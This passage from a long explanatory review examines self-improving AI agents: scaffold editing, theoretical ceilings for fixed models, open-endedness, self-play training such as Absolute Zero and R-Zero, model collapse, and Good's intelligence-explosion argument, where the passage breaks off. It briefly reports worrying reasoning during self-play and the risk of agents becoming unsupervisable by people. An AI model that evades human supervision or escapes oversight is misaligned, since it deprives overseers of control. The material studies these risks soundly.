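Compounding could still be present but hidden. The researchers point out that going from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than going from 0.0 to 0.1, so the agent might need to become a better editor just to keep making small gains. They consider the results consistent with compounding, but report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds and say the experiments do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

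A more direct test would take the meta agents from, say, rounds 0, 50, 100 and 150 of one run, keep each fixed, and have each try to improve the same working task agent with the same computing budget. If improvement@k kept rising from one meta agent to the next, the agent would be getting better at improving throughout the run. If it rose once and then stayed level, the agent would have learned a few useful techniques early and nothing after that. The transfer experiment compares only the starting meta agent with one later meta agent from each run, so it shows that the ability to improve agents increased but not whether it kept increasing.

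In the main runs, the agents also couldn't change the tasks, the scoring, the underlying model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which was random at the start. In every run, the agents soon came up with a form of a well-known method that adds a bonus for options that have had few tries. Averaged over paper review and robot rewards, the final score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for choosing at random throughout and 0.532 for a rule written by people. None of these differences was significant, but there was no sign that the rewritten rules, which grew steadily more complicated, beat the human one.

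## Where does improvement stop if the underlying model stays fixed?

An agent that rewrites only its scaffold must eventually stop improving, at least on a fixed set of tasks and with a fixed budget. Nobody knows how to predict at what level it will stop. The hyperagents levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and many other loops level off sooner. But the experiments suggest that agents often stall well before they reach the best performance the model allows.

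### The argument for a ceiling

The argument is that a scaffold decides which text the model receives and what happens to the reply, but the ideas come from the model. Because the weights are fixed, the model responds to a given text in the same way, apart from chance, however many times the scaffold is edited. Edits can therefore only bring out more of the ability the model already has, and once the scaffold brings out all of it, further edits won't help.

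Many of the gains so far fit this picture, including the hyperagents' large gain from simply correcting the format of their answers.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) compares the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Rearranging the workshop doesn't make the hands more dexterous, but a sharper tool lets the same hands make things they couldn't make before, which weakens the argument.

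### What a program can add

The premise that the scaffold only arranges calls to the model is the weakest, because a scaffold is a program in a general-purpose language such as Python and can do other work itself. A model that often gets long multiplication wrong can write one line of Python that does it correctly every time. The scaffold can also store more than the context window holds and fetch facts that were not in the training data, such as current exchange rates.

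The agent can also search for solutions. Suppose the model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts and a reliable test recognises a correct solution. With 200 independent attempts, the agent has a 98% chance of finding one, without any change to the model's weights.

In principle, a scaffold could even work without the model. It could generate every possible program in order of length and test each one, and it would eventually solve any problem that has a solution and a reliable test. But there are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible 100-character strings of the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, which is far too many to test. The model makes the search practical by proposing programs that are likely to work. Which problems an agent can solve therefore depends on how good those proposals are, how many it can test, and whether its verifier can identify a correct solution.

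Improvement still has a ceiling, because with a limited budget for model calls, computing time and storage, some scaffold is the best possible one. That scaffold may achieve far more than a single call to the model would suggest. But the agent has to find it, and it may be one that the model would never write.

### What a bounded score proves

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the ceiling argument a mathematical form. Let V(z₀) be the quality of the first draft on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ηₜ be the expected gain in round t. Then

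η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(z₀)

If the first draft scores 0.6 out of 1, later gains can total at most 0.4, so they must shrink towards zero over an endless series of rounds.

By itself, this result proves very little, because it is true of any score with a maximum, including a student's exam mark. It doesn't depend on the model staying fixed, since an agent that retrained its model every night would face the same limit. It also doesn't apply to measures without a maximum, such as how many transactions a program handles per second.

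A second result applies when the model's weights, W, stay fixed while the scaffold changes. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that a new scaffold can let the agent reach new solutions. For example, an agent might be unable to tell whether a repair has worked because one of its tests fails at random. If it writes a script that isolates that test, it can check repairs that it couldn't check before. The second assumption is that each set of weights has a highest quality, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. It follows that the agent levels off at or below V*(W), and that only a change to the model can raise this limit.

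The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about V*(W), which posits the ceiling that the argument was meant to establish. The assumption also doesn't specify how high the ceiling is. On a particular benchmark V*(W) could be 1, in which case the fixed model would not limit the agent at all. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured whether either assumption holds. Their model is still useful because it shows that an agent's abilities can change even when its weights don't, so someone monitoring an agent has to watch its scaffold too.

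Their own measurements do show gains shrinking. They gave a simple coding agent four rounds at each of 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain over the previous best score was 0.156 in the second round, 0.068 in the third and 0.029 in the fourth. But the agent stopped working on a task once it had passed it, so fewer and harder tasks remained in later rounds.

In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, the amount of code changed tended to fall from one saved version to the next. It also tended to fall, though somewhat more slowly, in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. Improvement that levels off is therefore weak evidence that the model has reached its limit. If a score has a maximum, gains must eventually shrink whether or not the scaffold is helping the model find solutions it couldn't find before.

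### Finding solutions faster or reaching new ones

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of improvement that can look identical on a benchmark. An agent may get faster at finding solutions it could already reach, or it may become able to reach solutions it previously could not. Faster search changes neither the set of tasks an agent can solve with its default permissions and information, which Lu calls its "native reach", nor the set it can solve with everything its rules allow, which Lu calls its "closure frontier".

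The paper's main example is a program that takes eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and combines them in pairs, like a knockout tournament, with four operations in the first row, two in the second and one in the last. Each operation is AND (1 if both inputs are 1), OR (1 if at least one is) or XOR (1 if exactly one is). All seven start as AND, and a repair agent has to change them until the program gives the required output for all 256 possible inputs. With three choices for each operation, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible programs, and each computes a different function.

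One version of the repair agent tries 2,187 programs in a fixed order until the verifier accepts one. This takes an average of 1,094 calls to the verifier, about half the length of the list. In a second version, whenever the verifier rejects a program, it also returns an input that the program got wrong and the correct output. The agent then skips every later program that gets this input wrong. It needs an average of 10.42 calls, because each example rules out many programs. If each example ruled out half of the remaining programs, about eleven examples would be enough to single out one of the 2,187.

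Feedback thus cut the number of verifier calls by a factor of 105, yet both versions can reach exactly the same 2,187 targets. (The saving in computing time is smaller, because the agent still has to check each program against the examples it has saved.)

Wider permissions increase the number of targets the agent can reach. If it may edit only the four operations in the first row, it can reach 3⁴ = 81 targets, and if it may edit all seven, it can reach 2,187. Lu also proves that some of the new targets were impossible under the narrower permissions, however well the agent searched. One example is a program that should output 1 if the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. For the input 11110000, the correct output is 1. Under the narrower permissions the last operation is always AND, so both halves of the program must produce a 1. But AND, OR and XOR all turn two 0s into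 a 0, so the second half produces 0 whatever the agent changes, and the program's output is wrong.

Both versions of the agent are ordinary search programs with no language model, and the problem is small enough to list every possible answer. The example makes the distinction precise, but it can't show which kind of improvement real agents achieve. In real agents, a prompt that helps the model notice its mistakes resembles the feedback, while access to the internet or to new files resembles the wider permissions. People usually decide whether to grant that access, so an agent may depend on them for its largest increases in reach.

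Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, looked for the same distinction in agents that do use language models. They measured pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. If an edit raises the chance of solving a task from 10% to 60%, the gain is 50 points with one attempt but nearly zero with 64, because both versions will almost certainly succeed at least once. A gain that persists over many attempts suggests that the agent can now solve tasks that were practically out of reach before.

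On LawBench, the task was to predict the criminal charges in a legal case. A new scaffold for GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, raised its success rate with one attempt by 25 points, putting it 16 points ahead of the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the original scaffold. With 64 attempts, however, the small model solved 53 of 100 tasks in its original scaffold and 56 in the new one, while the larger model solved 60. The new scaffold added seven tasks and lost four, so most of its benefit was greater reliability on tasks the model could already solve.

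Some scaffolds did help an agent find information it had been missing. One question in HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require information from more than one page, asks who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold used its second search to repeat the question, and in 128 attempts it never found the page it needed. A new scaffold, using the same model, searched instead for a name that had come up in the first search. It found the page in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

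On AppWorld's simulated apps, new scaffolds raised the share of hard tasks solved within 128 attempts from 83% to between 89% and 92%. Kim and colleagues suggest that scaffolds have more room to expand what an agent can solve when its actions can turn up new information. In LawBench, the model gets a fixed description of the case, and the scaffold mostly affects how the model uses that description and the accompanying worked examples.

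On hard HotpotQA questions, all 40 scaffolds from one run with Qwen3-8B did worse than the larger Qwen3-32B in the original scaffold, whatever the number of attempts. Putting more hard questions into the optimisation raised the success rate with one attempt from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the agent still solved no more of them in 128 attempts. The gap to the larger model at 128 attempts was only about five percentage points, so this is modest evidence of a limit. These agents were also not strictly self-improving, because a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the new scaffolds. An 8B model would probably have written worse ones, which strengthens the evidence.

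### How much freedom the evidence can support

The more programs an agent can turn itself into, the more likely one of them is to do well on the tests by luck. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when this becomes a fundamental problem.

They illustrate this with a learner that labels points on a line as plus or minus, according to the sign of a polynomial. A straight line can fit any labels on two points, but it changes sign at most once, so it can't fit plus, minus, plus on three. A polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times and can fit any labels on d + 1 points. If the learner may raise the degree whenever this improves the fit, it can label 20 points perfectly with a polynomial of degree 19, even if the labels came from coin tosses. Because it could have fit any labels, its perfect score is no evidence that it will label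 the next point correctly.

The capacity of a family of predictors (technically, its VC dimension) is the largest number of points that it can fit whatever their labels. The main theorem concerns the collection of all the predictors that an agent could turn itself into by following its own rules for accepting edits. If the capacity of this whole collection is finite, enough data will guarantee that the agent learns well, whatever the source of the data; otherwise, no amount of data can guarantee it. Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough, because many simple versions can together form a very flexible collection.

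The guarantee's main condition is that all the examples come independently from one unchanging source. An agent that chooses its own tasks or works on changing websites doesn't meet it. The guarantee also has to hold in the worst case. Wang and colleagues point out that large neural networks often do well on new data even though their capacity is far too high for such guarantees. So an agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee but won't necessarily fail.

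They propose a rule with two requirements for accepting an edit. The new version must reduce the error on separate data by more than chance could explain, and it must stay within a capacity limit that someone fixed in advance to suit the amount of data. If each accepted edit reduces the true error by at least τ, then

number of accepted edits ≤ (starting error − lowest possible error) / τ

For example, if the error starts at 0.40, can't go below 0.10 and must fall by at least 0.02 with each edit, the agent can make at most 15 edits. The rule makes each edit trustworthy but guarantees that improvement ends. It works only if the agent can't relax it.

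Limiting the length of a scaffold's code caps the capacity, but the cap is too high to be very useful. Code of up to 10,000 characters takes up to 80,000 bits, so the capacity could be as high as 80,000, and the analyst has only 200 test spreadsheets. Wang and colleagues consider finding a practical measure of capacity for real agents an open problem. Their theorem explains why an agent that is free to grow needs more and more test data to confirm that it is still improving, but it doesn't establish the limit of what an agent can do.

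### Stalling below the ceiling

Showing that an agent has stalled below its model's ceiling requires knowing that a better scaffold exists. One such case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the agent has to discover both the rules and the aim, and scores higher for completing levels in fewer moves. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 38.3 out of 100 on the public games in a simple scaffold. The same model reaches 100 in scaffolds developed with human guidance. Some of those scaffolds may work better on the public games than on new ones, but the gap is very large.

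Lehmann and Vahdati then had models build their own scaffolds and revise them twice, with no human help. Each model practised on five games and never saw its results on 20 others. Across 27 runs, the two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the practice games but by only 2.8 on the others, from a starting score of about 25. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so there may have been no real gain. The final scaffold did better than the first on the 20 other games in 15 runs and worse in 12.

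The gain was limited partly because the models replaced their scaffold every time, although they could have kept the old one. Picking the version with the best practice score would have raised the gain on the other games to 4.5 points. Two revisions are very few, and a longer search might have done much better. But the models' limits were clearly not the only thing holding these agents back, since people had already found far better scaffolds for some of the same models.

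Yusen Hu's Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), also found little improvement when agents met each task only once. Hu built on a method in which an agent collects lessons from its tasks in a growing set of notes, called a playbook. Hu first tested whether the component that writes the notes could itself improve with experience. On AppWorld, neither of two versions of this learning component reliably beat the ordinary method. With a smaller model, one version produced a much longer playbook and worse results.

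On Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tasks, agents that kept notes did not consistently do better than agents that learned nothing. To find out why, Hu used an automated procedure to examine 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, and in 35 the agent had also made mistakes. A failed task can therefore be a poor guide to what an agent should change. If a faulty test rejects a correct solution, the agent may write down a lesson that makes it worse. Because Hu chose tasks with many failures, these figures don't show how common such faults are in the whole benchmark.

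Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on introspection, likewise observe that most self-improvement loops level off quickly, and they mainly blame unreliable self-assessment. If they are right, better tests could help a self-improving agent without changing its weights.

### A better scaffold or a newer model

Changes to the scaffold greatly improved the performance of early models. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites results in which GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite tasks in an early scaffold and 28.3% in a later one.

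With newer models, the scaffold matters less relative to the model itself. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores on software tasks. In the minimal mini-SWE-agent scaffold, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5 raised the score from 52.8% to 76.8%. GPT-4o scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6% across scaffolds, and part of that difference may come from combining two models.

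*Beyond the Model* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing the same models in each scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. The elaborate OpenHands scaffold scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet.

A stronger model leaves less room for improvement, but this probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed about 47% of tasks in the simple scaffold, as in the survey, Claude 4 Sonnet would have to fail only 19% for OpenHands to have eliminated the same share of failures with both models. That would be a score of 81%, higher than the later and stronger Opus 4.5 achieved. Newer models probably also do some of what the elaborate scaffold used to do, such as planning and checking their work.

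This trend may be specific to programming, which model developers train for heavily and where even the simple scaffold lets a model run any command. On ARC-AGI-3, a recent model still gained more than 60 points from a better scaffold. An agent can also pursue both kinds of improvement, since much of the scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved helped other models too. But a scaffold that makes up for one model's weaknesses may become much less useful when the agent switches to a model without those weaknesses.

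## Can an agent keep inventing tasks worth learning?

An agent with good skills and sound tests still stops improving when it has nothing useful left to practise. Language models can write their own practice tasks, and training on those tasks has improved them without any problems written by people. But most of the gain tends to come in the first round or two, and later rounds may add nothing or make the model worse. A small supply of human examples or documents helps, though nobody has shown that it keeps improvement going indefinitely.

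Suppose the spreadsheet agent cleans all 200 test files correctly and has to invent its own practice. It might write a file with one misplaced comma, which it fixes at once, or delete a column and try to recover the numbers, which nobody could do. It might also write 50 files that differ only in the currency sign. The agent would learn almost nothing from these tasks, even if its tests judged every attempt correctly.

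An agent that learns by comparing good attempts with bad ones has nothing to compare when it always solves a task or always fails it. If it solves the task with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). This is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and falls to about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and to zero when p is 0 or 1. As an agent improves on a fixed benchmark, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, it gets closer to always succeeding.

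### What makes a process open-ended

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a process open-ended if an observer finds its results both novel and learnable. A result is anything the process produces, such as a task, a research paper or a new version of an agent. The observer sees the results in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting result T after seeing the first t results, and let E denote the average over random outcomes.

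The results are novel if, for every t and every T after it, there is a still later T′ for which

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In other words, whatever the observer knows now, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. The results are learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means seeing more results always helps the observer predict any given later result. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who follows another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper the student reads makes the later ones easier to predict.

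Random static on a television is not novel in this sense. Every picture is different, but the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and from then on each picture is exactly as hard to predict as the one before. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but the process isn't learnable because the earlier kinds of noise don't help predict the next one.

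A chess engine that has stopped improving is also not open-ended. During training, each version may have played in ways that a student of earlier versions didn't expect, but studying those earlier versions would still have helped the student predict its play. Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, open-ended for expert players for this reason. Once the chess engine stops changing, version 500 is no harder to predict than version 400. It may still play games nobody has seen, but they all come from the same fixed way of playing, just as every picture of static comes from the same noise.

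An agent that collects items in a game can count as open-ended for a while, because later items may be harder to predict and knowing the earlier recipes helps to predict them. But if the list of items is finite, no item can be harder to predict once the agent has collected the hardest one. Voyager's run was too short to reach this point. The answer also depends on whether buildings count as results as well as items, since players can combine Minecraft's blocks in an enormous number of ways.

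Hughes and colleagues call a process finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions only up to some time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Even that many tasks don't help much if they are too similar, and AdA gained new abilities more slowly after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

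No experiment can confirm that a process is open-ended forever, because every experiment ends. The learnability condition is also very strict, since it requires that the observer's predictions never get worse. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version that allows them to get worse, but only with a small probability.

### Open-ended for whom?

The definition depends heavily on the observer. Someone who knew the perfect strategy for Go, and judged AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero by its results against that strategy, would never find AlphaZero novel. An average player would be surprised early in AlphaZero's training but would eventually stop learning from its moves, while an expert could keep learning for longer.

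Continued learning also depends on memory. A person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles keeps learning until they start to forget the earlier ones. If they forget what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule becomes harder to understand.

This dependence on the observer is reasonable, because a task worth learning for a beginner may be useless to an expert. But it means that anyone who calls an agent open-ended has to name the observer. The observer also has to choose how to measure prediction errors without knowing the system in advance. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the results, make up more interesting ones and call almost any process open-ended.

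Hughes and colleagues argue that people should be the observers who matter most. An AI system with a better memory might keep finding its own discoveries learnable long after people had lost track of them. It would then no longer be open-ended for people, and they couldn't supervise it properly.

A person can't judge every task in a loop that generates thousands of them, so the program needs a stand-in to select the ones worth trying. Hughes and colleagues call this stand-in a proxy observer.

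### Ways to choose the next task

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search method rewards an agent for doing something it hasn't done before, whether or not this brings it closer to a goal. Suppose a robot in a maze gets points for ending up near the exit. If the direct route is a dead end, the robot may stay there, because leaving would first take it further from the exit. A reward for reaching new places would get it moving again.

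Hughes and colleagues summarise the wider argument that the steps towards a solution often look nothing like the solution, so a search that only accepts visible progress gets stuck. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run is consistent with this, since two ancestors of its best agent scored below their parents. But novelty alone is a poor guide. Agents that seek out whatever they can't predict may end up watching a source of random noise, and the spreadsheet agent could earn points forever by writing new kinds of gibberish if it were rewarded only for novelty.

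Another approach is to choose tasks of middling difficulty. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator, which writes requests that require software tools, and a solver, which tries to carry them out. The solver attempts each request eight times. If it succeeds two to six times, the generator gets the full difficulty reward of 1. One or seven successes earn about 0.58, eight earn 0.11, and zero earn 0. A solver with 1.5 billion weights averaged 47.8% on five tool-use benchmarks with this reward and 43.5% without it. A version that gave no difficulty reward for success rates outside 25–75% scored 44.1%, so the gradual decline in the reward seems to matter a lot.

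A success rate near 50% doesn't prove that a task is worth learning. An agent that guesses coin tosses will be right about half the time however much it practises. Measuring how much the agent improves after practising a task would be more direct, but doing this for every candidate task would take far more computing power.

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) develops tasks and agents together. Each agent trains on its own simulated terrain. The program makes small changes to the terrains and looks for difficult ones on which the agents' performance differs. It occasionally moves agents to other terrains, where something they learned earlier may help. According to Hughes and colleagues, after billions of training steps, POET's agents could solve terrains that agents trained directly on them could not. This is strong evidence that training on other terrains first can be useful. But people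 defined what a terrain can contain, so POET will run out of new challenges once its agents can handle every possible terrain.

None of these methods measures whether anyone would care about a task. An agent might succeed half the time both at cleaning a new type of invoice and at sorting customers by the third letter of their names, though probably only the first is useful. OMNI, from 2023, uses a language model to pick out tasks that people would find interesting. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, also has a language model write the code for each new environment, so it doesn't depend on a fixed list of terrain settings.

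Hughes and colleagues cite both as evidence that the approach may work. Voyager's curriculum uses a language model in a similar way and did far better than random choice, which is a weak baseline.

A language model learned what is interesting from human writing, so it may reject a dull-looking task that would have led to something useful, which is the mistake novelty search was meant to avoid. It may also overlook whole areas that people rarely write about, and asking it for more ideas won't necessarily reveal the gap. But without some judge of what is interesting, an agent could spend years proving theorems that nobody needs. A language model is probably a good filter for tasks that people already understand, but less reliable for new ones.

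### When a model sets its own problems

An agent can use new tasks to add skills or edit its scaffold, and the same tasks can also train the underlying model's weights. In self-play, a model writes problems and learns by solving them. Programs such as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against themselves, but the rules of Go determine who wins. A model that writes its own problems needs another source of correct answers.

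*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write its own tasks in Python. The model is given a few earlier tasks and writes a different program with an input for it. The training software runs the program twice and discards it if it fails, gives different results or uses a forbidden package. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the new task.

For example, the model might write a program that returns the second-largest number in a list, with the input [4, 9, 7]. Python runs the program and returns 7. The model can then practise predicting the output from the program and input. It can also practise finding an input that produces a given output, and [7, 8] is as correct here as the original list. In a third type of problem, the model writes the program from a description and some examples, and Python tests it on examples the model hasn't seen.

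The model attempts each problem several times. If s is the share of correct attempts, its reward for proposing the problem is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

r = 1 − s otherwise

The model receives a reward of 0.75 for inventing a problem that it solves in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 for one that it solves in six. It also receives a reward for each correct answer. The training algorithm uses both rewards to update the same weights, and the loop starts again. Zhao and colleagues started the loop with one program that returns its input unchanged.

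On standard coding and mathematics benchmarks, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its practice problems involved code. The best similar model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

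Absolute Zero is named for its lack of human-written practice problems, but its models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. This starting knowledge matters. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B started with an average score of 16.0 and gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-written problems. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that Llama occasionally produced worrying reasoning during self-play, and call for training methods that take safety into account.

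Python can't check most questions written in words. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, a different team from the one that tested self-correction, therefore use a vote. They start with two copies of the same model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question several times, and the training software treats its most common answer as correct. If a share q of the attempts give that answer, the challenger's reward is

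r = 1 − 2 |q − ½|

The reward is 1 if half the solver's attempts at a question agree and 0.2 if nine in ten do. The software also deducts from the reward for repeated questions. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, objects that the reward measures how confused the solver is. A confusing question doesn't help the solver learn to use tools unless solving it requires a tool or improves the solver's use of one.

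A more basic weakness of voting is that if six of ten attempts make the same mistake, training treats it as the correct answer and reinforces it. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that supervised themselves confidently settled on wrong answers. Its own method rewards the challenger for questions that several solvers disagree on. This should help when the solvers make different mistakes, but it can't reveal a mistake they all share.

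Some tasks, such as writing essays, have no single answer to vote on, so a judge has to score them. *J-Zero* (2026) points out that a fixed judge may limit how far the solver can improve, so it trains the judge along with the challenger and the solver. This removes one limit, but a judge that learns from material the loop generates could become more lenient.

In Tool-R0, the generator writes the request, the list of available tools and the correct tool calls. Simple checks confirm that the chosen tool is on the list, that the call includes every required input, and that the values appear in the request. Each round, the generator is first trained, then writes 10,000 candidate tasks. The software removes duplicates and tasks that the solver answers inconsistently, then selects 2,000. The solver trains on these in order of difficulty.

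After three rounds, the 1.5-billion-weight solver rose from 24.9% to 47.8%, slightly above the 43.6% to 46.1% that the same model reached when trained on any of four existing datasets. A model twice the size rose only from 44.0% to 48.5%. Tool-R0 reached only 30.4% when the generator and solver shared weights. Acikgoz and colleagues think that training for the two jobs changed the shared weights in conflicting ways. Absolute Zero gets good results with shared weights, so the problem may be specific to this kind of task or training.

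People also decide what Tool-R0 practises. They specify the subject areas, the number of tools and the number of calls, and the software picks from these settings for each new task. Acikgoz and colleagues added these settings because a model that is only told to write varied tasks tends to repeat a few familiar patterns.

### Later rounds add less

The *R-Zero* project page lists scores after each round. Each is the average of the mathematics score and the scores on three tests of general reasoning. The second column shows what the solver gained from an untrained challenger.

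| Model | Start | Untrained challenger | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.1 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 34.9 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.5 | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 38.7 |

The first round produced 95% of the smaller model's total gain and 81% of the larger model's. Practising on questions from the untrained challenger was enough to produce about half of each first-round gain, so much of the benefit came from practising on any reasonable questions, though learning to ask better ones also helped.

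Tool-R0 shows a similar pattern. When Acikgoz and colleagues extended training to five rounds, the two smaller models peaked around the third and then levelled off or got slightly worse, while the 3-billion-weight model was still improving at the end. In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-weight model seemed to level off on the kinds of problem it practised after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones kept improving. Larger models probably have more room to improve, but none of these runs is long enough to show where they would stop improving.

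*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with R-Zero, reports that both R-Zero and Absolute Zero often level off quickly and sometimes decline. It attributes this to the model reinforcing its own mistakes and to its questions drifting towards subjects it already handles well.

The loss of variety can be hard to see because differently worded questions can require the same calculation. For example, one question might ask how far a train goes per hour if it covers 60 miles in two hours, and another how many pages a printer makes per minute if it prints 60 in two minutes. *R-Diverse* calls this apparent variety a "diversity illusion". It also found that if the software checks for repetition only within each batch, the challenger can return to old patterns in later batches.

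### Training on self-made data

A model can lose variety even if none of its outputs are wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 practice tasks, and the next model learns to produce exactly the same mix. If a rare kind of task makes up 1% of the first model's output, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 tasks will be of that kind. If so, the next model and its successors will never write one.

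This narrowing is called model collapse. A simple way to measure it is H, the chance that two tasks picked at random are of different kinds. With n tasks per round, the average change is

new H = (1 − 1/n) × old H

With 100 tasks, variety falls by 1% per round. About 37% of it remains after 100 rounds, and less than 1% after 500.

A small but steady supply of fresh tasks from outside can make a large difference to the outcome. If on average one task in every 100 comes from the original source instead of the latest model, H eventually settles at about 66% of its starting value. With five in every 100, it settles at about 91%. These figures can't be used to predict how quickly a real system would narrow, because real models also combine what they have learned into new tasks.

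Chen and colleagues describe model collapse and loss of diversity as typical failures of loops with weak evaluators. A good verifier keeps wrong answers out of the training data, so mistakes don't build up from round to round, but it can't bring back a kind of task that the model no longer writes. It may even speed up the loss of diversity if it rejects unusual correct answers more often than ordinary ones.

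Yu and colleagues tested fresh data in a system called R-Few. It works much like R-Zero, but the challenger is given up to five human-written examples before it writes a question, and the solver trains on human examples as well as the challenger's questions. The examples came from a random 1% (about 2,300) or 5% (about 11,600) of a collection of 232,000. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. It includes SPICE, which bases its questions and answers on documents, and General-Reasoner, which trained on the whole collection.

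| Training | Outside material | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Few | 1% of the examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | 5% of the examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | All the examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The 1% sample improved on R-Zero by 1.7 and 1.4 points, and the 5% sample by 2.5 and 3.0. Part of this gain may come from learning directly from good human answers rather than from keeping the questions varied. Absolute Zero did slightly worse than R-Zero despite its more reliable verifier, probably because Python checks only code and these benchmarks mostly test other things. That comparison is rough, since Yu and colleagues took the figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE from another paper.

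With the larger model, R-Few did as well as General-Reasoner while using a twentieth as many human examples. But Yu and colleagues claim only that R-Few levels off later than R-Zero. Its set of human examples is also fixed, so in a long enough run they would stop being new to the model.

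## What does this mean for recursive self-improvement?

Agents that edit their own scaffolds show that a program can help improve itself and even get better at doing so. They don't show that this process speeds up without limit, and they don't change the underlying model. The companies that train the models run a much larger improvement loop, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work. An estimate from September 2026 puts the feedback in that loop below the level needed for progress to keep accelerating by itself. But the estimate relies on poor data, and changing one input is enough to reverse the conclusion.

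### Good's argument, step by step

I. J. Good made the classic case for an intelligence explosion in 1965. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build a machine that outdoes every person at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is one of those tasks.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people could, and that machine can design a better one again.
4. The improvements don't become so small, slow or expensive that the process peters out.

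Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion", but the fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find or a shortage of something else holds up the loop. However, the argument can start from a weaker assumption. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay, sets out a version that begins with an AI that is only slightly better than people at designing AI and doesn't have to be good at anything else.

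Skill libraries have little bearing on any of this, because a larger store of functions hardly changes how an agent writes the next one.

Self-editing agents are more relevant, because they test whether a machine can design a better version of itself. They can improve their own scaffolds, although their best results roughly match good human designs. The hyperagents also became better editors than the crude one they started with. The improvements level off in these experiments, which is evidence against an intelligence explosion, but only for scaffolds around a fixed model, whereas Good was thinking of the whole machine. The experiments also don't show whether people will ever build a machine that outdoes them at everything.

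### A simple model of feedback

Let the first gain be 10 points on some scale, and let every gain cause a further gain r times as large. If r is less than 1, the total is

10 + 10r + 10r² + 10r³ + … = 10 / (1 − r)

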